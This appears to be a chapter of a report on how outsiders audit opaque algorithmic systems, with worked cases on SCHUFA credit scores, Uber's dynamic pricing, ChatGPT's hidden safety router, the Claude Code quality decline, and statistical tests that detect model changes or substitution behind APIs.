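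The journalists found people with rather poor ratings even though SCHUFA held no negative information about them, such as an unpaid debt. They also found differences between versions of the score, in one case of up to 10% between versions 2 and 3. Some of SCHUFA's clients apparently still used version 2.

The donors were not representative, but neither finding required them to be. A few reports are enough to prove that someone without a negative entry can get a poor rating. The other finding compares two versions of the same person's score, so if both versions used the same data, the difference must come from the formulas.

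The journalists published these anomalies but no formula. Recovering one would have been hard. SCHUFA calculated separate scores for different industries and had several versions in use, so the journalists would have had to infer many formulas from the same 2,000 reports. Rare inputs would have made this harder. If 5% of the donors had missed a payment, for example, only about 100 people's reports could have shown how SCHUFA weighed the number, size and age of unpaid debts. SCHUFA answered the journalists' questions at length but forbade them to quote or summarise the answers.

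In March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a new score that adds up points for 12 published criteria, including missed payments and the age of a person's oldest credit card. The total ranges from 100 to 999, and people can see how many points they received for each criterion. This shows far more about SCHUFA's scoring than anyone learned from the donated reports.

The new score cannot be used to confirm or refute the 2018 findings because it uses a different formula. Some borrowers can demand an explanation of an individual decision, but a full check would require SCHUFA to release the old formulas or use them to recalculate the donated reports.

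The new score could, however, be a good test of the method. An auditor could collect a few thousand new scores, fit a surrogate without looking at the published points, and compare its weights with them. That would show how much a campaign like OpenSCHUFA can recover from 2,000 reports when the rule is simple and all the inputs are known.

### When the auditor's data are wrong

Some errors in the data do little harm. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica's file on reoffending within two years wrongly included 998 reoffenders. The county had assessed them less than two years before the data ended, and ProPublica had excluded non-reoffenders from the same period. This raised the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

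The extra reoffenders could not affect ProPublica's best-known result, because it covers only people who did not reoffend. Among them, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

An error distorts the results more when it is related to the factor under study. For an audit of AI assistants' recommendations in Bali, Pitenin compiled a list of 4,776 venues and used regression on 2,208 answers to find what the recommended venues had in common. Software had to match each name in an answer to a venue on the list.

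At first, venues listed in the Foursquare directory seemed to have 1.70 times the odds of being recommended, a statistically significant result. After Pitenin fixed the name matching, the odds ratio fell to 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.13). That interval includes 1, so the result shows no clear effect in either direction.

The original software had failed more often on venues that were not on Foursquare. An invented example shows how this creates a false effect. Suppose the assistants recommend 100 of 1,000 listed venues and 100 of 1,000 unlisted ones. If the software recognises 95 of the first group but only 58 of the second, the odds ratio is

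(95/905) / (58/942) ≈ 1.70,

although the assistants treat the two groups identically. An auditor should therefore measure matching accuracy separately for each group, not just overall.

Pitenin found a second false effect, which survived the correction for multiple testing. Venues with published opening hours appeared to have 0.54 times the odds of being recommended. The cause was 70 venues that Pitenin had added to the list after assistants mentioned them. These venues were almost certain to count as recommended, but they all appeared to have no published hours because the request for their details had left out opening hours.

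Norly, which sells tools for making businesses more visible to AI assistants, funded Pitenin's study. But Pitenin had published the analysis plan in advance and reported both errors.

### What carries over to language models

COMPAS and SCHUFA scores have a fixed set of inputs, even if outsiders can't see all of them. A chatbot can respond to any detail of a request, including its tone and the order of its sentences. To fit a surrogate, the auditor has to reduce the text to a few features, such as whether the user mentions a low income, and everything else in the text becomes an unrecorded input.

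A surrogate that records only what kind of venue the user wants cannot predict the differences that come from wording, which can be large in Pitenin's data. When Perplexity received the same question twice, on average 40% of the venues named in either answer appeared in both. When the question was reworded without changing its meaning, the overlap fell to 19%. For Gemini it fell from 45% to 30%, but for Claude it hardly changed.

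Repeating the same question also shows how accurate a surrogate can be. If a chatbot recommends a particular lender 70% of the time when asked the same question, no model can predict its individual answers correctly more than 70% of the time. The auditor should judge the surrogate by whether it predicts the 70% rate.

Tracing the lowest scores is unlikely to work on a chatbot. The method relies on each input adding its own amount to the score, and there is no reason to expect that of a language model, where one phrase can change the effect of another.

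Researchers can choose their queries much more easily with a chatbot than with a credit bureau. Pitenin describes an experiment by Baig and colleagues in which 12 language models chose between hotels with randomly varied features. A top guest rating raised a hotel's chance of selection by 31.6 percentage points, and a high price lowered it by 30.0. In Pitenin's own observational data, a venue's rating had no detectable relationship with whether the assistants mentioned it, but higher-rated venues were more likely to come first in an answer.

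These results do not conflict, because Baig and colleagues gave the models a list of hotels, while the assistants in Bali had to find venues by searching the web. An experiment that supplies the options measures how a model chooses among them, but not how an option gets onto the list.

It is also difficult to change only one thing in a piece of text. Replacing "Emily" with "Mohammed" changes the user's apparent sex, religion and ethnicity all at once. An auditor can vary these separately by using many names, and can repeat the comparison with many wordings. An auditor who tried 50 wordings on the fictional lender's chatbot might find that stating an income of $25,000 instead of $45,000 raises the quoted rate by an average of one percentage point. A customer who phrases the question another way could still get a different result.

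## Detecting a change of policy over time

A reconstructed rule describes a system as it was when users collected their results. To find out whether the company has changed the rule since, an auditor can compare the average result before and after a certain date, but averages also change for reasons unrelated to the policy.

### What else can move an average

Suppose volunteers collect 200 quotes from the fictional lender's chatbot in January and another 200 in June:

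| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-income customers | 100 quotes, average 9.3% | 40 quotes, average 9.3% |
| Higher-income customers | 100 quotes, average 8.3% | 160 quotes, average 8.3% |
| All | 8.8% | 8.5% |

The average quote falls by 0.3 percentage points, although the lender quotes each income group the same as before. June's volunteers simply had higher incomes. The auditor can separate a changed mix of people from a changed policy:

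change in average = Σ (new share − old share) × old average + Σ new share × (new average − old average)

The first sum measures the effect of the mix, which here is (0.2 − 0.5) × 9.3 + (0.8 − 0.5) × 8.3 = −0.3. The second sum measures changes within each group and is zero.

Like weighting, this correction works only for traits the auditor recorded. Following the same people through both periods also removes the effect of lasting differences between them that nobody recorded, but their requests can still change, for example if customers start asking about larger loans.

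Three other explanations can compete with a change of policy:

- **Outside trends.** If the central bank cuts interest rates in March, the lender's quotes may fall under an unchanged rule.
- **Seasons.** People may borrow for different reasons in January and June. Comparing June with the previous June avoids this problem.
- **Gradual rollout.** A company may move 5% of users to a new rule in March and the rest by July. The average then drifts as it would under an outside trend, and an auditor who treats March as the start will underestimate the full effect.

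### Uber's move to dynamic pricing

Uber's UK fares used to depend on the time and distance of a trip, and the company kept a fixed share, first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it began introducing dynamic pricing in London. Uber now sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the location, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors it has not disclosed.

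Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, compared drivers' pay before and after the change. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that supports gig workers, which requested the records of 258 drivers under the drivers' legal right to their data. The records covered more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. Each reply contained 40 to 45 files but no trip identifiers, so the researchers matched fares to payments by time.

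The result for hourly pay depends on what counts as work. An employment tribunal counted all the time a driver is available on the app, while Uber counts only the time spent driving to a passenger or carrying one.

| Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All available time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

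Dividing the first row by the second suggests that drivers had work for about 60% of their available time in the first year and 53% in the second. If so, longer waits account for roughly four fifths of the £3.14 fall. Uber's rules for allocating jobs could have caused the longer waits, but so could fewer passengers or more drivers. One driver told the researchers that there were 10,000 new drivers on the road.

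Uber's mean share of the fare stayed at 25%, but the median rose to 29%. Uber kept more than half of some fares and paid the driver more than the whole fare on others. It also tended to keep a larger share of expensive fares, so an average of the percentages can understate its share of the total. If Uber keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50, or 34%.

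Binns and colleagues estimated that the amount left for Uber after paying the driver rose by 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour of a trip. The comparison leaves out the year just before dynamic pricing, because a field in Uber's records stopped showing the passenger's fare in February 2022. The earlier figure therefore comes from 2020 to early 2022, which includes the pandemic, and Binns and colleagues do not say whether they adjusted either figure for inflation.

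**Inequality between drivers.** The records covered 114 drivers in both the year before the change and the year after. Of these, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The average for all 114 fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour. The paper calls this £1.45 drop larger than the drop among all drivers, which was £3.14. The figures may not be comparable, because the paper does not say whether it adjusted the £18.52 and £17.07 for inflation.

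Drivers who joined after the change earned more than the others, which raised the later average and hid part of the fall in pay. In the lender's case, a changed mix of people instead created a fall.

The researchers also plotted pay separately for the 93 drivers and the 21 drivers. The two groups' pay was similar before dynamic pricing and diverged afterwards. But sorting people by whether their pay rose or fell produces some divergence even if pay varies at random. A wider spread of pay across all 114 drivers would be better evidence of growing inequality.

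Binns and colleagues trained models to predict the pay for an Uber trip from more than 60 details. A model trained on 2021 trips explained 84% of the variation in pay in 2022, but a model trained on 2022 trips failed completely on 2023. The researchers concluded that dynamic pricing had made drivers' experience less useful. However, a model trained on 2017 trips explained 79% of the variation in 2023 and 83% in 2024. If the old patterns had disappeared, that model should have failed too, so unstable models or changes in Uber's records may explain part of the 2023 failure.

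### Uber's reply and the remaining explanations

The BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* reports that Uber said it did not recognise the figures and called some claims "totally false". Uber also said its average weekly share had been stable for several years, which is compatible with the study's mean of 25%. In TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025), Uber added that UK drivers had earned over £1 billion between January and March, up from the same period a year earlier. Total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if more people drive or drivers work longer hours.

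| Rival explanation | Does the study rule it out? |
|---|---|
| Different drivers | Largely, for the 114 drivers with records in both years |
| Inflation | Yes, in the main pay figures |
| Seasons | Largely, because it compares whole years |
| Gradual rollout | No; Uber published no dates, and drivers reported that the rollout lasted until summer 2023 |
| Changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers | No |
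| Unrepresentative volunteers | No; drivers with complaints about Uber may have been more likely to join |

The evidence is strongest for the change in how Uber divides fares, because no outside trend would turn Uber's fixed 25% share into one that varies from below zero to above 50%. The evidence about pay is weaker, and Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability.

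### Comparing places that changed with places that did not

An auditor can deal with outside trends by finding a group that the new policy did not reach. The estimate, called a *difference in differences*, is

(after − before, where the policy changed) − (after − before, where it did not).

A national fall in demand affects both brackets and cancels out, provided that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

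In a preliminary draft, *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, Kala (2026) applied this method to 1.91 million trips by 647 US drivers between 2021 and mid-2025. Drivers' accounts suggest that Uber replaced fixed rates per mile and minute with pay set by an algorithm in 6 states in March 2022 and in 25 more that September. The other 15 states in the data kept the old system.

The draft's estimates of the fall in pay per trip range from $0.69 to $2.41, and its main regression results are not significant at the 5% level. The evidence on inequality is clearer than in the UK study. After accounting for trip details, differences in pay between drivers widened in the states that switched but not in the others.

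Kala suggests that Uber's algorithm learned which drivers would accept less. Drivers who rejected fewer offers lost more, about 11 cents per trip for every 10-percentage-point difference in rejection rate. But the data included each driver's rejection rate only for their latest three months, so the new system may have changed those rates. When Kala estimated what the rates would have been without the new system, the link was no longer statistically significant.

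Passengers' fares fell by about $2.88 per trip and drivers' waits by about 1.6 minutes, whereas both had risen in the UK. The shorter waits would offset much of drivers' loss in pay. At the sample's averages, a driver earns $16.22 for about 34 minutes of driving and waiting, or $29 an hour. If pay per trip falls by $1.27, one of Kala's main estimates, and the wait by 1.6 minutes, the driver earns 8% less per trip but only 3% less per hour, or about $28.

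The new system may have worked differently in the two countries, or an influx of drivers with other causes may have affected the UK comparison. Drivers outside London could have served as a temporary comparison group in early 2023, but most of the drivers in the study worked in London, and nobody outside Uber knew the exact dates.

### Repeating the same request

With a chatbot, an auditor can keep the mix of requests constant by sending the same ones, called *probes*, at regular intervals. The results are still easy to misread, as a dispute in 2023 showed.

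Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks. They reported that performance had worsened substantially on some tasks, including checking whether a number is prime and writing code. Many people took this as proof that ChatGPT was deteriorating.

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, found that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT’s degrading capabilities* (2023), the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on this test and one that always answers "composite" scores 0%, although neither can recognise a prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared.

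The coding result had a similar flaw. The study checked whether the code ran but not whether it did what it should, as *ChatGPT Ain’t What It Used to Be* explains. AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* adds that the newer GPT-4 had begun to put non-code text around its answers. Such text can stop a program from running even if the code is correct.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that the models' behaviour had changed but found no evidence that they had lost ability. Slightly different prompts could still bring out the same skills. Willison, in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, suggested that users were noticing more flaws because the novelty had worn off. When an audit relies on complaints, this could also explain a rise in them, even if the policy has not changed.

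A change in a model's behaviour can still do harm. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, the computer scientist Vishal Misra described how software built on a model can start to malfunction when the model changes without notice. An auditor of hidden policies is looking for the change in behaviour itself, but would need a balanced test and several prompt wordings to claim that the model has become less capable.

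### Tests for small changes and substituted models

Repeating a long test every day is expensive, so researchers have developed cheaper ones. Most of them run through an API.

**Token probabilities.** Before a language model writes a token, it gives every possible token a probability. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers as follows:

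1. Send the letter "x" ten times, asking for one token in reply, and average each token's log probability. The averaging is necessary because the numbers fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same.
2. Do the same later and measure the average gap between the two sets of averages.
3. Shuffle the 20 replies into two random groups many times. If few shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, something has probably changed.

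In experiments on open models, this method could detect a single step of further training. But hourly tests at 5% significance would produce about 440 false alarms a year for each model. The researchers therefore counted only jumps of at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average when they monitored 189 live endpoints (models as served by particular providers).

They found 37 suspected changes in just over four months. They had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

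*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) detects changes from output tokens alone, using prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. With the randomness setting at zero, the model should always pick the more likely token, but when two are nearly tied, tiny computing differences can change which one it picks. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, after which the same token appears every time. To find such prompts, the auditor sends many short ones three times each and keeps those that receive different answers.

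An unchanged model can also repeat itself by chance. If each reply is equally likely to be either of two tokens, three replies will all match 25% of the time (2 × (1/2)³). The researchers therefore combine results from five prompts, comparing three new replies to each prompt with 50 older ones.

Daily monitoring of 53 endpoints for 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different model twice its size.

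**Likelihood tails.** A dishonest reseller might send only a tenth of requests to a cheaper model, which barely moves an average. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, look for individual replies that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. The auditor runs a copy of that model and gives each reply a score:

z = Σ (surprise − expected surprise) / √(Σ variance of surprise)

A token's surprise is minus the logarithm of its probability, and the sums run over all tokens in the reply. The auditor then picks the randomness setting that brings the total score closest to zero. This removes much of the effect of a provider's legitimate settings, which shift all the replies together. The auditor then counts the replies that still score above 3 and compares the count with the number expected from an honest provider.

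The test still has trouble with similar models and unusual settings. It almost never detected one substitute, an earlier release of the advertised model, when the replies were long. When an endpoint added its own system prompt, the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones.

**Multiple-choice answers.** Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to choose from a list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. As with random numbers, each model picks some options more often than others, so the auditor sends five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with those from a trusted source. An auditor could use the same test to compare answers from two dates. Changed settings can trigger this test too. When the researchers asked for a different answer style or format, it rejected the genuine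 DeepSeek model at least 99% of the time.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Sensitivity | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | An API that returns them, as 23% of endpoints did | Scored an altered model above an unaltered one 91.5% of the time | Unknown in live use | $0.14 a year for hourly checks |
| Output tokens alone | Prompts with near-ties, found on up to 78% of endpoints | About 90% by the same measure | Unknown in live use | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
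| Likelihood tails | The advertised model's weights | With 200 requests, caught 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings | At most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints | Under $0.16 per audit, plus computing |
| Multiple-choice answers | A trusted source of the same model | Over 99.5% correct decisions for four models, with all requests substituted | 5% by design | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit |

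### What logs and probes miss

Users' past records can reveal a change that nobody suspected at the time, and they show its effect on real people. Probes need a measurement from before the change, so an auditor who begins in June cannot test January's model unless the company still offers it, as OpenAI did with the versions in the 2023 dispute.

Logs, however, can miss a change that affects only requests no donor made, such as requests for quotes at incomes near $35,000. Investigators can send a probe with that income every day.

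Like other tests that use fake accounts or an API, probes can miss a change that affects only established users or only the app. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached the version of Grok on X, and a test of Grok's API might have missed them.

A test of the first token can miss a change that only makes replies shorter. A company that recognises a probe could also send it to the advertised model while treating ordinary requests differently. An alarm may also not matter in practice, because new hardware can shift the probabilities without any user noticing.

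Auditors can use the two methods together. If the lender's quotes to test accounts jump on 3 March, and donors in each income group start getting higher quotes that week, a change in the mix of customers probably doesn't explain the increase. Auditors would still need to check whether other lenders raised their rates at the same time.

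## Finding which part of a chatbot service changed

An auditor who has shown that a chatbot's answers changed may still not know what the company altered. Suppose the answers became shorter and more careless in March. At least six changes could have caused this:

- The company retrained the model, and its new weights favour brief answers.
- A new line in the system prompt limits the length of answers.
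- The router sends more messages to a smaller model.
- The company lowered the *effort setting*, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers.
- The software that handles memory drops earlier parts of a conversation, including the user's instructions.
- A fault on some of the company's servers corrupts the answers.

The auditor can tell these apart by changing one part of the service at a time and checking whether the problem remains:

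| What changed | Model name in the records | New chat, memory off | Former effort setting | Company's API | Same model from another provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same, or a new version | Careless | Careless | Careless | Careless, once it has the new weights |
| Router | Different | Careless | Careless | Normal | Normal |
| System prompt | Same | Careless | Careless | Normal | Normal |
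| Effort setting | Same | Careless | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Memory handling | Same | Normal | Careless | Normal | Normal |
| Server fault | Same | Careless at times | Careless at times | Careless at times | Normal |

Every pair of rows differs in at least one column. For example, a new system prompt and a lower effort setting both leave the API unaffected, but restoring the earlier effort setting undoes only the effect of the lower setting. Apps and APIs often give different answers even when nothing has changed, so the auditor should check whether the gap between them has grown.

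Real services can break these patterns. A company can replace a model without changing its name, and a bug in the router or memory software will look like a deliberate change to that part. A new chat may also carry over information from old ones. OpenAI, for example, keeps short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations for use in rare, high-risk situations.

### ChatGPT's safety router

In September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that a different model sometimes answered their emotional messages. Many complaints concerned GPT-4o, an older model that some users had become attached to. On 27 September, a user posted evidence on X of a hidden switch, and others reported similar results.

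Lex (2025) published *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* the next day. It covers 48 interactions from conversations with GPT-5, not GPT-4o. The technical data accompanying some replies listed the responding model as "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had not documented. That label is much better evidence of a router than a change of tone, which a new system prompt could also cause.

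The evidence about what triggered the switch was weaker. Lex compared two requests to shorten the previous reply. GPT-5 answered the plain request, while the safety model answered one that began "That's amazing, Nexus", using the tester's name for the chatbot. The second request added praise and a name, and the two requests followed different messages, so any of these differences could have triggered the switch. A better test would be to send four versions of the request (with and without praise, with and without "Nexus") in new chats, perhaps 20 times each, and count how often the model's name changed.

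OpenAI had announced the plan on 2 September in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It said it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. On 28 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI had started testing the system. He said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that the system switched models for individual messages on "sensitive and emotional topics", and that users could find out which model was active by asking.

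Lex argued that the two descriptions contradicted each other. They don't quite contradict, because OpenAI had given acute distress only as an example, but few readers of the first announcement would have expected a friendly request for a summary to qualify.

The users were therefore right that another model was answering, but they did not work out the rule. OpenAI did not publish how emotional a message had to be, whether earlier messages or memory counted, which accounts were in the test, or what share of messages it affected. The Decoder also reported a second hidden model, "gpt-5-a-t-mini", which seemed to handle requests for potentially illegal help.

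OpenAI soon changed the model as well as the router. eMHIC's *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT to Improve Handling of Sensitive Mental Health Conversations* reports that on 3 October OpenAI updated how GPT-5 handles distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says the company taught the default model to recognise distress better. An auditor comparing replies from August and late October would need to know which model produced each reply to tell the two changes apart.

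### The Claude Code logs

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, in which a Claude model reads and edits files on the user's computer. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, filed a public complaint on 2 April 2026 that Claude Code had become unusable for complex engineering. She based it on 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading a file or running a command).

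According to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), another engineer, Ben Vanik, did the data analysis. Vanik (2026), in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, used session logs saved between 30 January and 1 April and had Claude write the report. These were the main results:

| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
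| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Vanik also estimated how much Claude was reasoning. In early March, Claude Code began to hide the reasoning text, but each block still had an encrypted signature. In 7,146 blocks where the text was visible, signature length correlated closely with text length (0.971). By this estimate, the typical block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February.

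The report concluded that Anthropic had cut Claude's reasoning, that the cut had caused the decline, and that hiding the text had concealed the cut. It also suggested that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when demand was high.

**Problems with the measurements.** Judging by the edit count, the first period contained only about 1,160 edits, compared with nearly 15,000 in the third. Vanik also ran one to three sessions at a time in February but five to ten or more in March, across more projects. In March, 26% of requests came from subagents, helpers that Claude starts for tasks such as research. If the analysis missed some of the files these subagents read, Claude would seem to have read less than it did.

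The report also said that requests rose 80-fold in March, from 1,498 to 119,341, although the number of prompts hardly changed. But February's request count is probably incomplete, because the report lists 5,608 prompts for that month and each prompt normally needs at least one request.

Another widely repeated figure was 173 violations of a "stop hook", a script that catches phrases such as "should I continue?", compared with none before 8 March. Vanik wrote the script in response to the problem and added each phrase after an incident. The earlier count of zero is weak evidence of a change unless someone also searched the logs from before the script existed for the same phrases.

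The evidence for rationing is weaker still. In the report, typical signatures were 8.8 times as long in the hour with the longest ones as in the hour with the shortest, up from 2.6 times before the text disappeared. But the hour with the longest signatures, 1 a.m., had only 13 blocks. Without that hour and the one with the next fewest blocks, 50, the ratio is again about 2.6.

### Anthropic's reply and postmortem

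Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team first replied that hiding the text affected only the display. Cherny pointed to two other changes. Since 9 February, Claude Opus 4.6 had used *adaptive thinking*, which varies how long the model reasons. In early March, Anthropic had lowered the default effort from high to medium, with a notice in the app. Vanik answered that reasoning had stayed shallow even with effort set to maximum and adaptive thinking switched off.

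Hours later, Cherny examined five sessions from a different user. All had requested high effort, but Claude had produced no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts. This was surprising because the documentation for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, said that Claude always thinks when effort is set to high. Cherny suggested switching off adaptive thinking. One user said this helped enormously, but the user who had supplied the sessions still got poor answers.

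On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* named three causes of the complaints. This table compares the known changes with the logs:

| Date | Change | What the logs contain | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Adaptive thinking | Reads per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February | A real shift in the logs, but the postmortem does not explain it |
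| 4 March | Default effort lowered (restored 7 April) | 2.5 reads per edit that week, 2.2 the next | Right that Anthropic had reduced reasoning for many users |
| 5–12 March | Reasoning text hidden | Visible text fell from 100% of blocks to none | Right about the date, probably wrong about its importance |
| 26 March | Bug repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning (fixed 10 April) | 2.0 reads per edit that week, 1.6 the next | Could not identify the bug |
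| 16 April | System prompt limited the length of answers (removed 20 April) | Nothing, as the logs end on 1 April | Could not see it |

Hiding the text does not seem to have reduced reasoning. In the logs, the estimated length of the reasoning was about 560 characters just before the change and 600 after it.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* judged that the symptoms in the logs closely match Anthropic's three causes, but the dates fit less well. About two thirds of the fall in reads per edit happened before 4 March, when the first of the three changes took effect. If Vanik was already using maximum effort by then, the new default would not have affected those sessions. The release of Opus 4.6 in February may also have changed the model weights used in the sessions, if Vanik had used an earlier model until then.

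The postmortem therefore confirms that Claude Code got worse for many users, but not that this was the decline recorded in Vanik's logs. It does not mention adaptive thinking, so it does not explain the turns without reasoning. Anthropic's current guide, *Steering thinking*, says one conversation can contain turns with and without reasoning, so a turn without reasoning does not by itself prove a fault. Cherny's comparison is now harder to repeat because, according to Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking*, some newer models do not accept a fixed reasoning budget.

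**The cache dispute.** Users had also complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Another outsider, Sean Swanson, analysed 119,866 requests and found that from 6 March, Claude Code mostly cached conversations for five minutes instead of an hour. Reloading a conversation after the cache expires uses more of a subscriber's allowance.

Both the 26 March bug and an earlier change may have contributed to the fast-draining limits. The postmortem attributed them to the bug, and Agent Hypervisor concluded that the outsiders had the mechanism wrong. But the bug cannot explain a shift recorded on 6 March, and an Anthropic employee had confirmed that the earlier change was intentional.

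Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving scarce computing power. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged its infrastructure was stretched but attributed the decline to specific technical causes. Users cannot determine Anthropic's motives from session logs.

### Why three changes looked like one decline

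The changes affected different sessions at different times. The bug affected a session only after the user had left it idle for more than an hour. From then on, Claude lost its earlier reasoning at every turn, including its reasons for the choices it had made. The change to the default effort setting affected only people who kept that default.

| | Session never idle for an hour | Session resumed after an hour |
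|---|---|---|
| Default effort | Worse from 4 March to 7 April | Worse from 4 March, with a second problem from 26 March to 10 April |
| High effort chosen by the user | Unaffected until 16 April | Worse from 26 March to 10 April |

The new system prompt then affected all four groups from 16 to 20 April. A forum that mixed their reports would show a long, uneven decline, with some users insisting that nothing was wrong.

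A pool of logs from many users could separate the groups. Vanik's sessions all came from one engineer, so they cannot show how settings affected users in general. The University of Washington's *SyFI TraceLab* has logs of 8,058 sessions from 52 users of Claude Code and its rival Codex. A pool like this would be more useful if it records each user's settings and covers the right dates.

Anthropic's own tests failed for a different reason in each case:

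- **Effort.** The tests did find slightly lower performance at medium effort, but Anthropic considered the faster replies worth it. Users disagreed.
- **Deleted reasoning.** The bug passed code reviews and automated tests because it needed an idle session. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week.
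- **System prompt.** Several weeks of tests showed no decline. Anthropic then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

Idle sessions were rare for Anthropic's testers but common for at least one customer. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) reports having 11 idle sessions open and estimates spending more time in such sessions than in new ones.

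Outside tests can miss the same kind of problem. *The Claude Code Nerf*, a blog post from 7 April, noted that a daily benchmark of Claude Code still showed normal performance. A benchmark that starts a new session for every task would never trigger the idle bug.

### Server faults in August 2025

Anthropic's earlier incident also involved three overlapping problems, but these reached the API. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first began on 5 August, when a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long conversations. A routine change on 29 August made the error much more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests.

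About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. After one message went to the wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too, so some users had repeated problems while others had none.

In late August, two further faults disrupted how Claude selected words. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other could exclude the most likely next word.

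An auditor who tested only the app and the API might have blamed new model weights, because both got worse. Comparing providers would have helped, because misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and neither service had the stray characters.

Anthropic's tests missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Scores on a benchmark that checks only the finished task can stay level while users see more errors along the way. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

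### Complaints about Codex

Investigating widespread complaints does not always uncover a large fault. In autumn 2025, many users said that OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, had been getting worse since a new model launched on 15 September. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reported for the Codex team that a week's investigation had found no large problem that would explain a steady decline.

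The team checked the service one layer at a time. Staff switched to the same setup as customers, and engineers removed more than 60 optional features to reduce the number of possible causes. They tested different hardware, different versions of the app, and two months of prompt changes. They also found two extra blank lines in the text sent to the model, but these did not affect performance.

They did find some smaller problems. Codex performed slightly worse on older hardware, and a bug that made it switch languages mid-answer affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also got worse each time it summarised a long conversation to make room for more, and a growing share of sessions included such summaries. Users were also connecting more external tools to Codex. Some users may therefore have had worse results because they were using it differently.

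OpenAI stood to benefit from this conclusion, and outsiders could not repeat most of the tests. The investigation does not support the theory of one large, hidden downgrade, but it also does not show that individual users were mistaken.

### What a user group should check first

A group that suspects a hidden change should start with evidence that may disappear and checks that cost nothing.

1. **Save the records.** Claude Code deletes old logs by default, and Vanik lost most of January's this way. Members should also note the app version, model, effort setting, subscription and time of each session.
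2. **Look for an announcement.** Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) is a public incident notice about the server faults, and Anthropic's *Changelog* lists changes to Claude Code by version and date. OpenAI had announced its safety router 25 days before users exposed it. A matching date suggests a cause but does not prove it.
3. **Repeat old tasks.** Members should rerun requests from before the suspected change, with the same files and instructions. If the results are as good as before, the users' work may have changed instead. Small differences need the statistical tests used to detect a changed model.
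4. **Compare model names.** If the name changes only for certain messages, the router is the likely cause. Helpers need checking too, because InfoQ reports that Claude Code sometimes delegates tasks to the smaller Haiku model, which users can see only in detailed logs.
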